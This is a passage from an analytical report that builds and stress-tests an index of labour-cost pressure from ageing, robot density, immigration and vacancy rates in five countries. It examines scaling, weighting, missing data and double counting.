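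A high old-age ratio and a high vacancy rate both add to cost pressure. Openness to immigration reduces it, so that scale is reversed and the most closed country scores highest. Whether robot density raises or lowers the pressure is debatable, because robots can be a sign that labour is expensive or can free workers for other jobs. High density is first counted as adding to pressure, which Korean pay in electricity and gas weakly supports, and the ranking is then tested with the opposite assumption.

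### Putting ageing on a scale

The most common way to normalise a measure gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1:

score = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum).

Germany has the lowest projected ratio for 2054, at 59.7, and Korea has the highest, at 84.5. Japan's is 80.0, so its score is (80.0 − 59.7) ÷ (84.5 − 59.7), or 0.82. A country that scores 0 has the least pressure of these five countries but can still have a lot. Germany's projected ratio for 2054, for example, is higher than Japan's ratio today.

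The table gives the scores for the 2054 level and for the increase since 2024, using the OECD ratios.

| Country | Ratio in 2054 | Score | Increase from 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 84.5 | 1.00 | 55.2 | 1.00 |
| Japan | 80.0 | 0.82 | 25.1 | 0.15 |
| Italy | 76.6 | 0.68 | 34.6 | 0.42 |
| China | 64.2 | 0.18 | 41.1 | 0.60 |
| Germany | 59.7 | 0.00 | 19.9 | 0.00 |

Korea and Germany hold their places, but Japan falls from second to fourth and China rises from fourth to second.

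Using the increase is defensible because employers and governments have had time to adjust to the current age structure, and Japan's services still run at a ratio of 55. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, robot adoption also followed the change in age structure rather than its level.

The index uses the level in 2045 rather than the increase since 2024, because a utility hiring in 2045 has to recruit from the people alive then, however quickly the country aged. China's large increase would still leave it with 64 older people per 100 of working age, compared with 80 in Japan, so it would be odd to conclude that Chinese utilities had the harder job. A government deciding in 2045 whether to keep its mandate also faces that year's cost, whatever the cost was in 2024. The increase serves as a test of the ranking.

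The scores slightly exaggerate Korea's pressure for most of the 2040s because they are based on figures for 2054, when Korea will have overtaken Japan.

### Adding robots, immigration and vacancies

For robot density, the 2024 figures are more useful than the 2025 ones because they place Italy between 166 and 294. That range translates into a score between 0 and 0.12, which is precise enough to use without guessing. Italy installs more robots than any European country except Germany, according to *La robotica* (2026), a brief from Italy's state investment bank, CDP, but that doesn't narrow the range.

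Openness is measured by the migrant share of the population, the only earlier measure with a figure for all five countries. The shares are not strictly comparable, but the gaps between Germany, Italy and the three Asian countries are too wide for this to matter much. The number of foreigners admitted for work would be closer to what utilities need, but it is available for only three of the five countries. That is 60% coverage, below the minimum of 65% that the European Commission guide recommends for every measure and every country.

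Vacancies are the national rates for all industries, because the figures for utilities are too patchy to compare. China has no comparable rate.

The table shows the score for each measure in brackets after the figure. The index is the unweighted average of the four scores.

| Country | Old-age ratio, 2054 | Robot density, 2024 | Migrant share | Vacancy rate, 2025 | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
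| Japan | 80.0 (0.82) | 446 (0.27) | 2.5% (0.87) | 2.6% (1.00) | 0.74 | 1 |
| Korea | 84.5 (1.00) | 1,220 (1.00) | 3.8% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.00) | 0.70 | 2 |
| Italy | 76.6 (0.68) | 166–294 (0–0.12) | about 11% (0.43) | 1.7% (0.53) | 0.41–0.44 | 3–4 |
| China | 64.2 (0.18) | 166 (0.00) | 0.06% (1.00) | missing | 0.30–0.55 | 3–4 |
| Germany | 59.7 (0.00) | 449 (0.27) | 19.1% (0.00) | 2.4% (0.89) | 0.29 | 5 |

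China's vacancy rate is missing, so its score is a range covering every vacancy rate between Korea's and Japan's. China ranks above Italy if its rate is higher than roughly 1.6 to 1.8%, depending on Italy's robot density. If its rate is as low as Korea's, it stays ahead of Germany by less than 0.005. Averaging China's other three measures would give a single score of 0.39, but this assumes that its vacancy score is also 0.39, which means a vacancy rate of about 1.4%, and there is no evidence for that. The OECD handbook quotes the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Donald Rubin, who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because it makes the data look complete.

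China's true rate might also be outside that range, which would affect the other countries' scores. If it were 3.5%, China would become the maximum, Japan's vacancy score would drop from 1.00 to 0.68, and Korea would overtake Japan although nothing had changed in either country. The same reversal happens with any Chinese rate above about 2.9% or below about 0.4%. Japan's lead of 0.04 over Korea is therefore too small to mean much.

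### What equal weights imply

Even with equal weights, a one-point change counts for more in some measures than in others. The vacancy rates run from 0.7% to 2.6%, a range of only 1.9 percentage points, while the old-age ratios cover almost 25 points. As a result, one extra percentage point on the vacancy rate adds as much to the index as a 13-point rise in the old-age ratio, a 10-point fall in the migrant share or 555 more robots per 10,000 employees.

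The first of these exchanges is hard to defend. A difference of thirteen points in the old-age ratio is more than half the gap between Germany and Japan in 2054 and will take decades to develop, whereas a recession can move a vacancy rate by almost a percentage point within a year. If Japan's vacancy rate fell below about 2.1%, Korea would rank first.

Averaging also lets a good score offset a bad one. Korea has the highest possible score on ageing and robots and the lowest possible score on vacancies, and its average is a fairly high 0.70. *Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of training slides from the Joint Research Centre, shows that this can give strange results. One option scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, a second scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. The first two average 5.5 and the third only 5, so averaging ranks a delicious but dangerous option above one that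 is acceptable on both counts.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores and then takes a root, which penalises uneven scores. For two scores it is the square root of their product, so Caperna's three options get 4.2, 3.2 and 5.0, and the balanced option ranks first.

Whether one measure should offset another depends on the pair. Immigration can make up for ageing, because a foreign recruit fills the same post as a young citizen would have. Few vacancies today can't make up for ageing in this way, because Korea's weak demand for workers in 2025, for example, won't supply any operators in 2045. Yet in the index, that weak demand cancels out a quarter of the possible pressure.

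### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of the table below changes only one choice. A range means the rank depends on Italy's robot density or China's vacancy rate.

| Version | Korea | Japan | Italy | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| Increase in old-age ratio | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 2–3 | 5 |
| Robots reduce pressure | 4 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 5 |
| Korea's robot density capped | 2 | 1 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
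| China's old robot density | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| Eurostat projections | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| No vacancies | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| Double weight on age | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| **Highest and lowest rank** | **1–4** | **1–3** | **2–5** | **2–5** | **3–5** |

Reversing the direction of robot density changes the ranking the most. Korea's index falls from 0.70 to 0.45, which puts it fourth, because its factories now count as a source of operators. The evidence that robots make a Korean mandate more expensive is too weak to rule this version out. Omitting robot density avoids having to choose a direction and puts Korea second or third, depending on China's vacancy rate.

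Korea's density also distorts the scale for the other countries. Germany and Japan have more than two and a half times China's density, yet both score only 0.27 because Korea's is so much higher. One remedy is to cap an extreme value at the next highest, here Germany's 449. Germany's index then rises from 0.29 to 0.47, and the country could rank anywhere from third to last. By the European Commission guide's rule of thumb, Korea's figure is not extreme enough to need capping, but the rule is a weak test with only five countries.

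Using the older figure for China's robot density does not change the country's place in the ranking. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), gives China 567 robots per 10,000 employees for 2024, compared with the revised 166. Using 567 moves China from the lowest density of the five countries to the second highest, but raises its index by about 0.1 at most, to between 0.37 and 0.64. The increase is small partly because density has only a quarter of the weight in the index and partly because Korea's much higher density widens the scale.

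The Eurostat test assumes that the gaps the OECD found for 2050 also hold in 2054, which lowers Italy's old-age ratio by 10 points and Germany's by 8. Italy's age score falls from 0.68 to 0.45. China's projection is unchanged, but its score rises from 0.18 to 0.38 because Germany's lower ratio moves the bottom of the scale. The order of the countries stays the same. This version mixes Eurostat's method with the UN's, so it is better as a test than as a replacement.

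Leaving out vacancies puts Korea well ahead, with 0.93 to Japan's 0.65. This version is probably better than the one with equal weights, because today's vacancy rates are a poor guide to the 2040s and don't fit with the other three measures. Among the four countries with vacancy figures, the correlation between the vacancy score and the index is about −0.28, so a country with more vacancies tends to rank slightly lower, even though the index is supposed to count vacancies as pressure. By the European Commission guide's thresholds, a correlation this weak means the index barely reflects the measure. Four countries are too few for a reliable correlation, but the result gives no reason to keep vacancies in.

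If vacancies are excluded, China has no missing data and scores 0.39. Italy ranks above it only if its robot density in 2024 was higher than about 245. The European Union's average was 231, according to the IFR, so Italy could rank above or below China.

Doubling the weight on age also puts Korea first, but only by 0.76 to 0.75. Japan would keep its lead under this weighting if the age figures were for 2045.

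For the geometric mean, the scores are rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, because Korea's zero for vacancies would otherwise make its whole index zero. Japan then gets 0.71 and Korea 0.54, a much wider gap than before. But the floor of 0.1 is arbitrary, and with a floor of 0.01, Korea drops to 0.30 and Italy could overtake it. The geometric mean limits how far high scores can offset low ones, but it makes the result depend heavily on how one treats the lowest score, and Korea's lowest score comes from its least useful measure.

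Another method compares countries in pairs, which avoids both the scale and the offsetting. A country wins a pair if it is under more pressure on most of the measures, and its total is its wins minus its losses. Japan beats Italy on all four measures and Germany on three. Korea beats both on three. Japan and Korea draw, because Korea leads on age and robots while Japan leads on immigration and vacancies. Whatever China's vacancy rate is, Japan comes first or shares first place with Korea. As Caperna notes, this method works poorly with few countries, and it treats Germany's lead of three robots over Japan as equal to Korea's lead of 774. Still, it shows that the top two places don't depend on how the scores are scaled.

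Changing the measure of openness affects the ranking less than one might expect. Using long-term arrivals per 1,000 residents instead of the migrant share keeps Japan, Korea, Italy and Germany in the same order, though China would have to be dropped because it would have only two of the four measures. Using admissions for work would move Germany above Korea, but only because that measure excludes EU citizens. If all arriving EU citizens were counted as workers, Germany would be the most open of the three countries with data and would return to last place.

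### Counting ageing more than once

Ageing has a quarter of the weight in the index, but its real influence is larger because it also affects the other measures. If two measures capture the same thing, that thing gets the weight of both. According to the OECD handbook, index builders often drop or give less weight to closely correlated measures to avoid this, but they should also consider what each measure means.

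The correlation between the age and robot scores is not much help with so few countries. It is 0.72 for the four countries with exact figures for both, and 0.30 without Korea. A rough alternative is to use Acemoglu and Restrepo's larger sample, in which ageing accounted for 35% of the variation in robot adoption. If we very loosely count the same share of the weight on robot density as weight on ageing, ageing has about 34% of the total weight instead of 25%. This mostly favours Korea, which scores 1.00 on both measures.

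Vacancies could add more double counting, because every retirement leaves a post to fill. Today's figures show little sign of this, since Korea is ageing the fastest of the four countries but has the lowest vacancy rate. If Korea's vacancies rise with retirements in the 2030s, an index calculated then would count its ageing three times.

Immigration partly offsets the effect of ageing, because governments short of workers tend to admit more foreigners, as Japan has done. Ageing therefore raises Japan's score on one measure and will probably lower it on another. The index uses today's migrant share, so it misses any further increase in immigration and may exaggerate the pressure Japan will face in 2045.

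Germany ranks last in the main ranking largely because the index counts immigration twice. Expected immigration already lowers Germany's projected old-age ratio, and the index then gives it another 0 for its large migrant population. Without the openness measure, Japan, Korea and Italy keep the first three places, with scores of 0.69, 0.67 and 0.40 to 0.44. Germany scores 0.39 and China between 0.06 and 0.39, so Germany would most likely be fourth.

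Any lower weights for the overlapping measures would be guesses, because nobody knows how much of each measure reflects ageing. Readers who distrust the other three measures can use the age score alone, which gives the order Korea, Japan, Italy, China, Germany.

### Spain, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States

None of the four comparison countries has enough comparable data to be ranked. Spain and Poland have figures for age and vacancies, the United States for age and robots, and the United Kingdom only for age. Each has at most half the measures, below the 65% minimum.

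The known figures still limit how high Spain and Poland could score. Both had vacancy rates of 0.8%, nearly as low as Korea's, and neither was among the ten countries with the highest robot density, so their densities were below 294. Even if they were as closed to immigration as China, Spain's index could not exceed 0.46, nor Poland's 0.38. Spain would therefore rank below Japan and Korea, though perhaps above Italy, and Poland would rank below all three. Spain is almost level with Italy on age alone, but its low vacancy rate keeps its limit down.

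The United Kingdom and the United States will still have much younger populations than Germany in 2054. The American robot density of 307 is between Italy's and Japan's. Both countries rank low on the age measure, but ranking them more firmly would require comparable vacancy rates and migrant shares.

Adding the four countries to the age scale changes the scores of the original five. The United States now has the lowest value, 42.9, so Germany's age score rises from 0 to 0.40 and China's from 0.18 to 0.51. Germany's index is then 0.39, slightly above the bottom of China's new range of 0.38 to 0.63, so Germany is no longer certain to rank last. Japan, with 0.76, still ranks above Korea.
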